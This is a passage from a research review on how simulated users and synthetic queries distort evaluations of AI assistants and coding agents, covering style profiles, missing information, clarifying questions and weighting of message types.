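Sample messages can convey habits that are hard to put into words, but the model has to work out which features belong to the person's style and which to the topic. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) tested this by giving models a few texts by an ordinary writer and a summary of what to write next. The models imitated people's news articles and emails reasonably well but had difficulty with informal writing in blogs and forums. Terse messages to an assistant probably have more in common with forum posts than with news articles or emails.

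Dou and colleagues had GPT-4o extract more than 25 attributes of the user from each real conversation, including spelling, politeness and reactions to suggestions. Prompts with only the writing attributes produced simulated messages that were far too long. Interaction attributes worked better, partly because they included message length. GPT-4o still had trouble making grammatical mistakes, writing in fragments and avoiding formal mathematical notation. It also followed the interaction attributes less closely as the profiles became more detailed.

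Newer models behave similarly. Jeong and colleagues repeated the maths test with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. When told only to act as a confused student, the models scored 2.75 and 3.05 out of 5 for overall similarity to the real users. Adding a profile and a length range raised the scores to 3.59 and 3.73, but there was still an obvious gap between the models and the real users.

Making a model more "user-like" in general can exaggerate how real users behave. When Jeong and colleagues pushed Qwen strongly towards the user's side, 57% of its messages as a student expressed doubt and 25% contained a mistake, compared with 34% and 10% for real users. The push also made the simulator less faithful to individual profiles, so different simulated users began to sound alike.

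### RealUserSim

*RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) combined instructions with sample messages. It built style profiles of 7,275 people from a later release of WildChat, using only English conversations with GPT-4o in which the user had written at least three substantive messages.

GPT-4o read each person's messages and wrote up to 15 commands, most of them with quotations that show the simulator how far to take the command. One command is "Request additional examples or options when unsatisfied", and one of its quotations is "share 10 more". Profiles could also include details such as age and education. An automatic method inferred some of these details, and it was right 64% of the time when checked.

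To test the profiles, Zhu and colleagues selected 600 WildChat conversations and had GPT-4o write a task intent for each. A simulator then pursued the same goal with an assistant, once with the task intent alone and once with the person's profile as well. A GPT-4o judge decided whether each simulated conversation matched the real one on five dimensions. The researchers removed any quotation that came from the conversation under test so that the simulator couldn't copy it.

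| Dimension | Task intent only | With profile |
|---|---|---|
| Personality and mood | 7.2% | 39.0% |
| Linguistic style | 6.2% | 26.2% |
| Technical knowledge | 93.3% | 93.2% |
| Way of sharing information | 7.7% | 36.0% |
| Pacing | 6.5% | 32.0% |
| Overall | 24.2% | 45.3% |

Zhu and colleagues call the very low match rates without a profile the "Formalism Ceiling", meaning that the model writes correct, well-punctuated and wordy prose whoever it is supposed to be. The overall figures include technical knowledge, which matched nearly every time anyway, so they understate both the initial problem and the improvement. The average match rate for the other four dimensions rises from 6.9% to 33.3%.

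Linguistic style improved least. Even with a profile, the simulator's style failed to match the real user's in almost three-quarters of conversations, although the prompt told it not to "clean up" the writing. One real student began a message with "Class 6th ncert civics questions can u list three things". Without a profile, the simulator opened with "Hi there!" and a formal request about the roles of government. With a profile, it wrote "hey can u tell me 3 things" and ended with "easy words pls". This was much closer, but the real message had no "hey" and didn't ask for easy words.

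Zhu and colleagues argue that the quotations keep the simulator from overdoing a trait. As evidence, they point out that linguistic style matched less often in travel conversations (17%), where 41% of users had lost all their quotations, than in business conversations (30%), where 24% had. But travel and business conversations differ in many other ways. A better test would run the same profiles with and without their quotations.

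Another limitation is that GPT-4o wrote the profiles, played both the users and the assistant, and judged the results, so it may have rewarded features it had itself picked out as typical of a person. It is also unclear what score a perfect simulation would get, since two real conversations by the same person might not always match. The rise from 6.2% to 26.2% is good evidence that profiles help, but neither figure is a reliable estimate of how often a person would be fooled.

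### Real styles and scripted emotions in customer service

Zhu and colleagues also tried the profiles on τ-bench, the customer-service test described earlier. GPT-4.1 was always the agent, and six models took turns playing the customer. Each of the six was tested with the original instructions, with the task alone, and with the task plus randomly chosen WildChat profiles. GPT-4o produced the task-only version by removing the hand-written directions about tone, emotion and manner. The table shows the percentage of tasks the agent completed. Figures with profiles are averages of three runs.

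| Simulator | Airline: original | Airline: task only | Airline: real profile | Retail: original | Retail: task only | Retail: real profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.0 | 50.0 | 41.3 | 60.5 | 77.2 | 74.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 42.0 | 48.0 | 46.0 | 49.1 | 50.9 | 56.6 |
| GPT-5 | 46.0 | 48.0 | 44.7 | 75.4 | 77.2 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 | 64.0 | 69.3 | 63.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 44.0 | 38.0 | 45.3 | 53.5 | 63.2 | 47.7 |
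| Claude 3 Sonnet | 52.0 | 52.0 | 49.3 | 65.8 | 72.8 | 76.3 |
| Mean | 48.7 | 48.3 | 45.1 | 61.4 | 68.4 | 64.9 |

The agent did better on the retail tasks without the hand-written directions, whichever model played the customer. The largest gain was 16.7 percentage points, with GPT-4o. The average score on the airline tasks hardly changed. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the directions made the retail tasks artificially difficult. The scores alone don't prove this, because customers who really are upset may also be harder to serve.

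When told "You are extremely distraught", Llama 3 70B, playing a customer, wrote stage directions for sobbing and choking back tears, whereas GPT-4o wrote "I'm really upset right now." Zhu and colleagues call this exaggeration "Directive Amplification". Across the benchmark, GPT-5-mini's messages averaged 1,218 characters with the hand-written directions and 514 without them, while the directions barely increased GPT-4o's use of words expressing frustration. Because the same instruction produces different customers in different models, scores obtained with different simulators aren't comparable.

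Adding the real profiles lowered the agent's average success by 3.2 points for the airline and 3.5 for retail. From conversations that had succeeded without a profile and failed with one, Zhu and colleagues identified three ways in which style caused trouble:

- A terse customer left out necessary details. The task was to cancel two particular bookings, but the customer wrote "proceed with cancelling the reservations as listed", and the agent cancelled four.
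- The agent misread an aggressive style. It took "GIMME A REFUND PLS" as a request to cancel, though the task was to get compensation.
- An agreeable customer gave in too soon. The task was to insist on a refund five times and then give up without cancelling, but the customer agreed to cancel at the first attempt.

Terseness sometimes helped. Claude 3 Sonnet normally volunteered information that the customer was supposed to withhold, and a terse profile made it hold back.

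Zhu and colleagues present the failures as a realistic stress test, but their prompt may have caused some of them. It tells the simulator to give the profile's style "HIGHEST priority" in every message. It also says that the task determines the content, but a model may neglect the less emphasized instruction when the two compete. A real customer who is determined to get a refund doesn't forget about it just because they tend to write "ahh yes". In that example, the agent lost the point because the simulator failed to play the customer properly.

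The average declines are also small compared with the noise. Each of the 50 airline tasks is worth two points, so a drop of 3.2 points amounts to fewer than two tasks. Across the three runs, which assigned different profiles to the tasks, a model's score varied by an average of 8.0 points for the airline and 5.9 for retail. Profiles even raised the agent's retail score with GPT-5-mini and Claude 3 Sonnet, and its airline score with gpt-oss-20b.

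The result for gpt-oss-20b is especially puzzling. It had by far the largest fall in retail, 15.5 points, yet Zhu and colleagues say that it ignores the part of the prompt containing the profile. If so, the profile can hardly have caused the fall. Without this model, the average decline shrinks to 1.1 points in retail but grows to 5.3 for the airline. The experiment shows that a change of style can affect an agent's success, but it doesn't reliably estimate how much harder real customers are.

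### The right average with the wrong spread

A simulator can avoid wordiness and theatrics and still misrepresent a product's users. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *The Coverage Illusion*, compared real and synthetic queries on the website of the Danish National Encyclopedia. The site's search system looks for relevant passages in about 240,000 articles, and a language model writes an answer from them. If the system finds none, it declines to answer.

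The researchers took 1,000 real queries from the site's logs. They also had 1,000 synthetic ones, which GPT-5.2 had written from the encyclopedia's articles. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote each of these in the style of a terse user, following an instruction to produce a "short keyword-style search phrase (5-10 words)" with no full sentences or questions.

| | Real queries | Synthetic keyword queries |
|---|---|---|
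| Mean length | 7.0 words | 6.5 words |
| Median length | 5.5 words | 6.0 words |
| 1 word | 8.8% | 0.2% |
| 2–3 words | 18.5% | 10.9% |
| 4–7 words | 42.2% | 57.9% |
| 8–15 words | 23.9% | 30.5% |
| 16 words or more | 6.6% | 0.5% |
| Keyword style | 40.4% | 94.8% |
| Contains a question mark | 29.8% | 10.6% |

The simulated queries closely matched the real ones in mean length, but they included almost no long queries and almost no single-word queries, which made up about one in eleven of the real ones. The instruction also produced keyword-style queries nearly every time, though most real queries were not in that style.

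The choice of queries changed which version of the search system scored higher. In one version, a language model drafts an imaginary answer to every query, and the system searches for passages that resemble the draft. The other tries an ordinary search first and uses a language model only if that finds nothing. On real queries, the version that searched first scored 4.08 out of 5 and the one that always drafted an answer scored 3.94. On the synthetic keyword queries, the version that searched first scored 4.47 and the other scored 4.61. A developer who relied on the synthetic set would have chosen the version that gave real users worse answers and took almost 50% longer.

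GPT-3.5 Turbo also rewrote the synthetic queries as conversational questions, which averaged 14.4 words, twice the length of real queries. Testing with them still ranked the two versions in the right order, but by only 0.01 points. Similarity to real queries in average length was therefore a poor guide to whether testing with a set of queries would identify the better system.

Hussain and Nielbo give more weight to vocabulary than to the missing one-word queries as a possible cause of the reversal. Real users tend to name a topic, such as "Menneskets anatomi" (human anatomy), which an ordinary search can match to the article. The synthetic keyword queries used a wider range of words. Drafting an answer increased the share of synthetic queries for which the system found a source by 32.9 percentage points, compared with 14.2 for real queries. The result comes from a single Danish encyclopedia,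 and the scoring rule gives the minimum mark whenever the system declines to answer.

Hussain and Nielbo's headline comparison is less convincing. They say that synthetic queries imply that over 90% of searches need a language model, whereas only 27.8% of real queries do. But the 27.8% is the share of real queries for which ordinary search found nothing, and the same share was no higher than about 38% in any of the synthetic sets. The synthetic queries exaggerated the need for a language model, but by much less than the headline comparison suggests.

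### Terse users in a varied population

Applying the same style instruction to every message produces only one kind of user. Terse users are only part of the population, and they differ among themselves. Zhu and colleagues grouped the people in their WildChat profiles by 48 style traits and found eight clusters, including one of people who write terse commands in lower case and another of polite experts who write several sentences at a time.

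Query length also varies with the task and the person. In *Understanding and Modeling Heterogeneous Search Behavior*, Abu Onq, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave 64 participants the same six search tasks, displayed as images so that nobody could copy the wording. Participants wrote longer queries for the most demanding tasks than for the easier ones, and those aged 50 or over wrote longer queries than those aged 18 to 42. A single word limit for simulated users would remove both differences.

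Adding a person's age, gender and language to the prompt recovers only some of this variety. In the same study, simulated queries had an average similarity of 0.11 to the real ones (1 means identical in meaning) when the prompt included nothing about the person. Demographic details raised this to 0.37. Adding interview material about how the person searched raised it to 0.68, but few developers can interview their users at such length.

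Longer descriptions don't guarantee variety either. Bhattacharyya and Singla (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, found that simulated people became more alike as their personas became more detailed. *MirrorBench* (2026) reports a related trade-off across six simulator models between how human the messages seemed to a judge and how varied their vocabulary was.

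A developer can also ask for variety directly. The prompt in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) tells a model to invent a set number of distinct personas and make them as diverse as possible. This avoids giving every user the same style, but the most diverse set isn't representative, because it gives rare types as much room as common ones. A representative set has to match how common each type is among real users. On the Danish encyclopedia's website, for example, 27% of real queries had three words or fewer and 31% had eight or more.

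## The difference between a curt tone and missing information

When a developer tells a simulator to "be terse", its messages lose greetings, courtesies and full sentences, but they may also lose facts that the assistant needs. If scores then fall, the developer can't tell whether the assistant handles curt wording badly or lacked necessary information.

### One task, four messages

Suppose a user has a list of names with some repeats and wants a function, a reusable piece of code, that removes them. The function should be in the programming language Python. Names that differ only in capital letters count as repeats, and the function should keep the first copy of each name without changing the order. A hidden test runs the function on the list "Ann, Bob, ann" and expects "Ann, Bob". The user could send any of these messages:

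| Version | Message | Fair score |
|---|---|---|
| Full and formal | Hello. I have a list of names with some repeats. Could you please write a Python function that removes them? It should ignore capital letters, keep the first copy of each name and leave the order unchanged. Thank you. | Pass or fail on the hidden test |
| Full and casual | hey ive got a list of names w some repeats, can u do a python function to get rid of them? caps dont matter, keep the first one of each n dont change the order | Pass or fail on the hidden test |
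| Short but complete | python: dedupe names, ignore case, keep first, same order | Pass or fail on the hidden test |
| Short and incomplete | dedupe names | Pass for any reasonable way of removing repeats, or for a useful question |

Every message except "dedupe names" contains the same facts, so the same test is fair to all the others. An assistant that passes with the formal message and fails with the casual one has a weakness, and the score should show it. The short but complete message has nine words, so it meets even the invented prompt's limit of fewer than ten. A message can be complete under a tight word limit, though probably not if the task has many more details than this one.

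"Dedupe names" leaves out the rule about capital letters, so the assistant could reasonably write a function that treats "Ann" and "ann" as two people, which fails the hidden test. It could also reasonably explain how to remove repeats in a spreadsheet, since the user hasn't mentioned Python, or ask to see the list.

Comparing scores for the formal message and "dedupe names" would mix the effects of tone, length and information. To measure the effect of one, a developer has to change it and hold the others fixed.

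### RealSWE

In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) separated style from information in tests of coding agents. They started from SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks built from GitHub problem reports. The agent receives a report and a copy of the project's code, and succeeds if its changes pass a set of hidden tests. The reports tend to be long and orderly because they were written for other programmers to work from.

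To see what developers write to agents, Kim and colleagues took the first request from each session in a snapshot of the SWE-chat logs and kept those that asked for new code or a repair. They then discarded 871 of these 1,589 requests, mostly because an agent or another tool had written the text, and were left with 718.

The researchers recorded what kinds of information each request contained. Nearly all had a problem statement, which describes what is broken or what feature the user wants. A bug report could also include the desired behaviour, the steps that reproduce the fault and details of the computing environment. A feature request could include a motivation. Anything else, such as a link or a date, counted as additional information.

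In 88% of the real requests, the user gave a problem statement, sometimes with additional information, but none of the other kinds of information listed in the table. The same was true of just 7% of the 1,229 benchmark tasks, which came from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. The table shows how often those other kinds appeared.

| Information | Real requests | Benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Bug reports: desired behaviour | 5.4% | 73.5% |
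| Bug reports: steps to reproduce | 8.9% | 66.9% |
| Bug reports: environment | 3.3% | 25.9% |
| Feature requests: motivation | 8.9% | 96.1% |

The real requests also differed in style from the benchmark tasks. Of the requests, 87% were casual and 51% contained commands, while 94% of the tasks were formal and about 89% consisted of statements. A simulator that phrased every message as a command would use commands almost twice as often as these developers did.

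Kim and colleagues then built 381 "task families", 192 for bugs and 189 for features. Each family is a set of descriptions of one task, with the same code and hidden tests, that differ only in style and in the information they include. The researchers wanted to be able to remove any kind of information, so they used only tasks that had every kind. For 101 bug reports that lacked only the environment details, they took those details from the test's own set-up. GPT-5.4 sorted the sentences of each description by kind of information and rewrote them in the most common real style, which was casual, confident, phrased as a command and not in the first person.

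For the main experiment, the researchers used one sparse description from each family. As in the real requests, about three-quarters had only a problem statement and the rest had additional information. One description reads, in full, "Add a `skip-checks` option to the `runserver` command." Seven models attempted every task three times with the original description and three times with the sparse one. The table shows the average percentage of tasks they solved.

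| Model | Original description | Realistic description |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9 | 45.9 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1 | 43.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7 | 41.6 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1 | 44.0 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4 | 40.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1 | 36.7 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1 | 30.1 |

Every model did worse with the realistic descriptions, by 6.4 percentage points on average. Performance fell by 9.1 points on bug fixes and 3.7 on feature requests. Most models also took slightly more steps and cost about 6% more per task, so they seem to have searched the code for what the description left out, without always finding it.

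MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, passing Qwen3.7 Plus, which costs about two and a half times as much per task. A developer who relied on the original scores might have paid more for a model that was no better on realistic requests. But first place and the last three places didn't change, and MiMo's lead over Qwen is only half a point, less than either model's variation between runs. Kim and colleagues do find a statistically significant shift in the gap between the two. This is good evidence that sparse descriptions hurt Qwen's score more than MiMo's, but much weaker evidence that MiMo is now the better model.

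### Style and information tested separately

Kim and colleagues ran further tests on the two DeepSeek and two MiMo models to find out what had caused the fall. They first compared the original descriptions with casual rewrites that kept all the information. The average change was 0.0 points for bug reports and −1.8 points for feature requests, and none of the eight comparisons was statistically significant. The margins of error allow for an effect of several points, so style may still matter a little.

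This experiment is like comparing the full formal message about the list of names with the full casual one. The researchers changed formality and phrasing but did not ask for brevity, so the result provides little evidence of how well agents handle a message like "python: dedupe names, ignore case, keep first, same order".

They then removed information from the casual bug reports one kind at a time. Taking out the additional information, the environment and the steps to reproduce the fault lowered success by only 1.8 points in total. Taking out the desired behaviour as well lowered it by another 8.0 points on average, a significant drop for all four models. For feature requests, removing the motivation lowered success by 3.4 points on average, but the effect was clear for only one model.

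A bug report may describe a crash that occurs when the user enters nothing, but not specify whether the program should display an error or carry on. The agent has to choose, and the hidden tests may accept only one choice. Some of the eight-point fall is therefore probably due to reasonable repairs that the tests rejected. The risk is greatest for tasks from SWE-bench Pro, whose descriptions come with a list of requirements stating the behaviour that the hidden tests check. Kim and colleagues merged that list into the description before sorting it, so removing the desired behaviour could remove the details the tests depend on.

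The experiment has other limits. Each agent received one message and no follow-up, whereas real developers often correct an agent or reject its work. Kim and colleagues tested none of the leading models, such as GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5, which might be better at working out what a user wants. They also gave every task the majority style, so the set is less varied than real requests, of which only about half contained a command and some were formal.

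The real requests, though sparse, were about as long as the benchmark's descriptions, averaging 1,427 characters compared with 1,417, or roughly 240 words each. A user can describe a problem at length, or paste in a long error message, and never say what should happen instead. A developer simulating requests like these should therefore control which facts the simulator includes.

### Information that arrives over several messages

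A real user can add the missing details later, but this only helps if the assistant uses them well. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested this by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces. The instructions covered six kinds of task, including maths problems, programming and writing summaries. For example, a problem about a boy making snowballs became the question "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and four facts, such as how many he makes in an hour and how many melt.

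Each of 15 models received the tasks in three forms: the original instruction, the instruction reworded as a list of pieces in one message, and the same pieces spread over a conversation. In the conversations, GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. The list controls for rewording. If the pieces had lost information or become hard to understand, scores would fall with the list too.

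Models given all the reworded facts at once, in the list, scored 95.1% of what they scored with the original instructions. In conversation, their scores fell by 39% on average. Most of the loss therefore came from receiving the facts gradually and little from the rewording, although smaller models were more sensitive to rewording.

The models tended to guess at missing details, propose a full solution too early and then keep it even when new facts contradicted it. A model's score in its best runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between its best and worst runs on the same task more than doubled. Repeating all the facts in a final message raised GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, still below the 93.0 it scored with the original instructions.

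The scoring is fairer to the assistant than in a test with one incomplete message, because the missing facts arrive later. The assistant can also try again after each new piece, and one correct answer is enough. Laban and Hayashi concede that revealing one fact at a time can seem unrealistic and adversarial. But in a smaller experiment with two models, splitting an instruction into just two pieces made results much less reliable.

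The simulator still causes some failures. When Laban and Hayashi checked several hundred conversations by hand, they found errors that put the assistant at a disadvantage in fewer than 2%. The share may be much higher among difficult tasks. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) selected the tasks that an assistant failed most often in this kind of test, then had to discard 6 of 25 programming tasks and 3 of 23 maths tasks because information had gone missing or become distorted. Tasks with this fault tend to be among those failed most often, since even a perfect assistant can't reliably solve them.

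Studies from 2026 still find the problem, though its size varies. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (Handa and Azad, 2026) simulated 1.5 million conversations in which ten models answered questions that required several facts. Splitting the questions across messages lowered answer quality by 11.7% when the models could search a document collection using everything the user had said so far, and by 16.3% when each search used only the latest message.

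For some of the search methods Handa and Azad tested, much of the loss appeared as soon as they reworded the questions, before they spread anything over several messages. This qualifies the finding that style hardly matters to coding agents. A capable model can understand the same request in many forms, but a search system that compares the words in a query with those in a document may not. The Danish encyclopedia described earlier is such a system, and the wording of the queries affected which version scored higher.

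*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) reports losses of up to about 30% in conversations where users also revise what they want. After the training described in *Found in Conversation* (2026), five models came within about 8% of the scores they had originally achieved when given all the facts in one list, and some matched them. But the simulated user in that paper never changes its goal or takes anything back, so the training may help less with real people.

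### Letting the assistant ask

The simulated users in these conversations supply facts whether or not the assistant asks for them. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests whether assistants ask. GPT-4o wrote vaguer summaries of the 500 problem reports in SWE-bench Verified, and coding agents worked from the full report, the summary alone, or the summary with a simulated user who had the full report and could answer questions. This user, also GPT-4o, answered only from the materials it was given and otherwise replied that it didn't have the information.

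In the condition with a simulated user, the researchers required each agent to ask the user questions. This raised the number of problems the agents solved by up to 74% compared with the summary alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full report, while Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54% of its own. None of the models fully made up for the missing information.

When asking was optional, the agents were much worse at judging when to do it. They almost never asked a question if their instructions didn't mention questions. The instructions were then changed to allow questions if anything was unclear, and the agents received a random mix of full reports and summaries. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask questions for 44% of the summaries. Telling it that questions were critical to success reduced this to 18%, and it asked needlessly for only 3% of the full reports. The same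 encouragement made Llama 3.1 70B ask questions for 93% of the full reports, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked at all.

Asking probably helps less with real users. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user may be unusually cooperative. It also had information about which files needed changing, which people reporting a fault often lack. And the summaries were vaguer than many real incomplete reports, which tend to keep error messages and code fragments that an agent could use.

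Missing information matters far more when the assistant can't find it elsewhere. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks based on software jobs from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, that each paid at least $4,000. The agent had to build new software from an incomplete request, so it couldn't infer the client's wishes from an existing program. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks without contacting the client, 49% after asking a simulated client questions, and 75% when it had the complete requirements from the start. GLM-5.3 Flash completed 5%, 39% and 71% under the same three conditions.

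These gaps are many times larger than the eight-point gap in RealSWE, where agents could often work out the desired behaviour from the project's code. A general-purpose assistant that receives "write email to landlord" is closer to the freelancer's position, because it cannot look up what is wrong with the flat.

### When the hidden answer contains an unstated rule

If the user's message leaves out something the hidden answer requires, a failure may be the fault of the test. The clearest example comes from *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which ran agents on 48 tasks. Each task had one fully specified version and six in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. *AM-Bench* tested five models with each of four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools) and repeated every test three times, for 20,160 runs in total.

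To succeed, an agent had to complete the task and obey all the constraints in the full request, including any it hadn't received. With full information, agents completed the task in 77.0% of runs and succeeded in 76.5%. When the constraints were missing, they completed it in 77.5% of runs but never succeeded, because they broke rules that the request no longer mentioned.

That zero doesn't show that the agents were careless, but the test's design doesn't fully explain it either. Some of the rules protected login details and other restricted data, which a cautious agent might leave alone without being told. But even a cautious agent couldn't know which of two public sources a rule required without being told.

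Incomplete information also changed how the models ranked. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates with full information, but ranked fourth and fifth out of five when success rates were averaged across the incomplete versions. This may be partly because some models' guesses happened to match the hidden requirements more often.

A test that allows only one reply can also penalise a sensible question. Suppose 30 of 100 messages lack information that the hidden answers depend on, and two assistants each answer 56 of the 70 complete messages correctly. One guesses at the other 30, matches the hidden answer in 10 and finishes with 66. The other asks a good question each time and finishes with 56. If a simulated user answered those questions and the assistant then did as well as it had on the complete messages, it would get another 24 right and finish with 80, which is 14 more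 than the assistant that guesses.

### Three remedies and their costs

One remedy is to accept several answers. For "dedupe names", the hidden test could accept both "Ann, Bob" and "Ann, Bob, ann". This keeps the test quick and automatic, but the developer has to foresee every reasonable interpretation. "Write email to landlord" has too many interpretations to list, so the grader would have to accept any email that suits a plausible situation. An assistant can also pass with an answer that this particular user didn't want, which makes the score somewhat less meaningful.

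Li and colleagues checked that their tests accept different programs that meet the same requirements. This is good practice, but a program that meets a different, equally reasonable set of requirements would still fail.

Developers can find out which omissions matter. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee et al., 2026) removes details from a task and runs agents on it several times. If every attempt succeeds, the agents were able to infer the missing detail, and the original test is still fair. If only some succeed, the result depends on a guess. If all fail, the detail was probably essential.

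Shortening a request for all users aged 18 to 34 to "Find me all users" creates a different task, and an agent that lists everyone has done it correctly. To find such cases, Pu and colleagues look for tasks where every attempt fails in the same way, then have a model judge whether the agents did what the shortened request asked. They found 18 among 233 shortened tasks from one benchmark and removed them. This check requires several runs of every task, and the results depend on the agents used, because one model may infer a missing detail that another cannot.

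Another remedy is to give credit for asking. At a minimum, a grader should not count a clarifying question as a wrong answer. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) sorts cases where an agent takes no action into clarification, refusal, postponement and empty output. Li and colleagues go further and score understanding separately. After the agent finishes questioning the client, one copy of it builds the software and another answers questions about what the client wants. The copy that builds the software never sees these questions, which might reveal a requirement.

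Huang and colleagues estimated what asking would have been worth without simulating any replies. Whenever an agent had asked a question, they replaced its result with its average success on the full version of the same task:

estimated score = (1 − C) × J + C × F

C is 1 if the agent asked a question and 0 if it didn't, J is its actual result (1 for success, 0 for failure), and F is its success rate with full information. If an agent asks a question but fails to finish, and it succeeds in two of three runs with full information, its score for the failed run rises from 0 to 0.67.

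With this adjustment, average success on tasks with missing goals rose from 12.5% to 36.6%. On tasks with missing constraints, it rose only from 0% to 3.2%, because agents seldom asked about rules they had no reason to suspect. The adjustment also moved the NullClaw harness, whose agents asked questions in 26.6% of runs, from 2.3 points behind the Codex harness to 6.4 points ahead.

The method needs few resources, but it assumes that any question, however vague, gets a complete answer. It would also reward an assistant that asked about everything. A developer who gives credit for questions therefore has to include complete messages and count unnecessary questions, as Vijayvargiya and colleagues did. Pu and colleagues point out that even useful questions interrupt the user, delay the work and can erode trust, so their paper also reports the improvement in success per question.

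The most realistic remedy is to let the simulator reply. The assistant can then ask for the missing information and continue, and the developer can score the result against the original hidden answer. In tests by Pu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 39% of tasks with two details removed when it could not ask about them, and 81% when it could. A task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

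This turns a batch of single messages into a set of conversations, which take longer and cost more to run. The simulator can also make mistakes, so Li and colleagues had a second model check every simulated reply before the agent received it, which adds to the cost. A simulator that always answers fully will make asking questions look more productive than it is with real people. If its style instruction is too strong, it may omit facts that a real customer would give, as some of the terse profiles in RealUserSim did.

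The simulator also needs a complete task intent for every message, and the invented prompt doesn't provide one. If the assistant responds to "write email to landlord" by asking what the email is about, the simulator would have to make up a reason for writing, and a different reason each time would mean a different task.

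## How the share of questions and content requests sets the score

A batch of realistic, complete messages can still produce a misleading score if it contains them in the wrong proportions. An assistant that answers questions well but writes clumsy emails will look better the more questions the batch contains. The overall score is a weighted average:

overall score = sum over types of (share of that type × success rate on that type)

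Suppose assistant A succeeds on 90% of questions and 60% of content requests, while assistant B succeeds on 78% and 80%. If 70% of the messages are questions, as in the invented prompt, A scores 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 = 81.0 and B scores 0.7 × 78 + 0.3 × 80 = 78.6. A different mix would change both scores even if the assistants stayed the same.

| Share of questions | A | B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
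| 85% | 85.5 | 78.3 | A |
| 70% | 81.0 | 78.6 | A |
| 62.5% | 78.75 | 78.75 | tie |
| 60% | 78.0 | 78.8 | B |
| 40% | 72.0 | 79.2 | B |

A's score depends heavily on the mix, while B's hardly moves because B is about equally good at both types. Among the real users described earlier, Copilot's sent about 85% questions, which would put A seven points ahead. ChatGPT's consumer users sent 55% to 60%, which would put B slightly ahead. The tie falls where A's lead on questions exactly offsets B's lead on content requests:

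tying share of questions = B's lead on content ÷ (A's lead on questions + B's lead on content) = 20 ÷ (12 + 20) = 62.5%

If one assistant is better at both questions and content requests, no mix of the two can reverse the order. This may be why the order of 15 models stayed the same, though their scores changed, when *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) weighted the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, in three ways. One of the weightings counted scientific and quantitative subjects double. The exam subjects share a multiple-choice format, so they probably have more in common than a factual question and a request for a cover letter do.

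Rankings are less stable on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), the website that produced LMSYS-Chat-1M. Visitors to the site vote for the better of two models' replies. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 135,634 votes on 53 models and found that the order of the models varied with the kind of prompt. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and AI, so programmers' needs weigh heavily in the overall ranking. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) gives an example of a model that moves from third place to first on prompts that ask for something highly specific.

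### The combination of type and style

A developer can get the shares of content requests and terse messages right and still get the wrong score, because the score also depends on how many messages are both. Suppose that half of all messages are terse, half are content requests, and the assistant succeeds on 50% of terse content requests and 90% of everything else. The assistant would score 70% if every terse message were a content request, and 90% if none were.

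| | Terse content requests | Terse questions | Longer content requests | Longer questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All terse messages are content requests | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 70% |
| Terse messages are evenly spread | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 80% |
| All terse messages are questions | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 90% |

All three batches match the two targets, but their scores differ by up to 20 points. To choose between them, the developer needs to know how often real users send each combination of type and style. This requires labelling each message in a sample of real messages for both, because separate counts don't show how the two overlap.

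### Asking the simulator for a percentage

Writing the query mix into the simulator's prompt is the easiest way to set it, but this works badly if the simulator writes one message per call. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked models to reply "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise, repeating the request in separate calls. When the requested probability was 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro replied "1" only 2% of the time. All eight models they tested switched abruptly at about 50%, giving almost all zeros below it and almost all ones above it. Raising Gemini's randomness setting to its maximum made almost no difference.

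Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested a ratio of 70 to 30. GPT-4o chose the more likely option in all 200 calls. When the researchers swapped the two percentages, it switched to the other option, so the percentages evidently affected its choice, but it did not treat them as probabilities. A simulator that treated the invented prompt's ratio this way would write only questions, and A would beat B by 90 to 78.

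Training a language model to be an assistant seems to make this worse. In all three model families that Jang and colleagues compared, the assistant version's output was further from the requested shares than the original model's.

Models match a requested share more closely when they write the whole batch in one response, probably because they can take account of what they have already written. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked 11 models to produce one of two outcomes 70% of the time. The median error was about 6 percentage points when a model produced 1,000 results in one response, and about 31 points over 1,000 separate calls. In the experiments by Jang and colleagues, a single list of examples came even closer to the requested shares, with an average error of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

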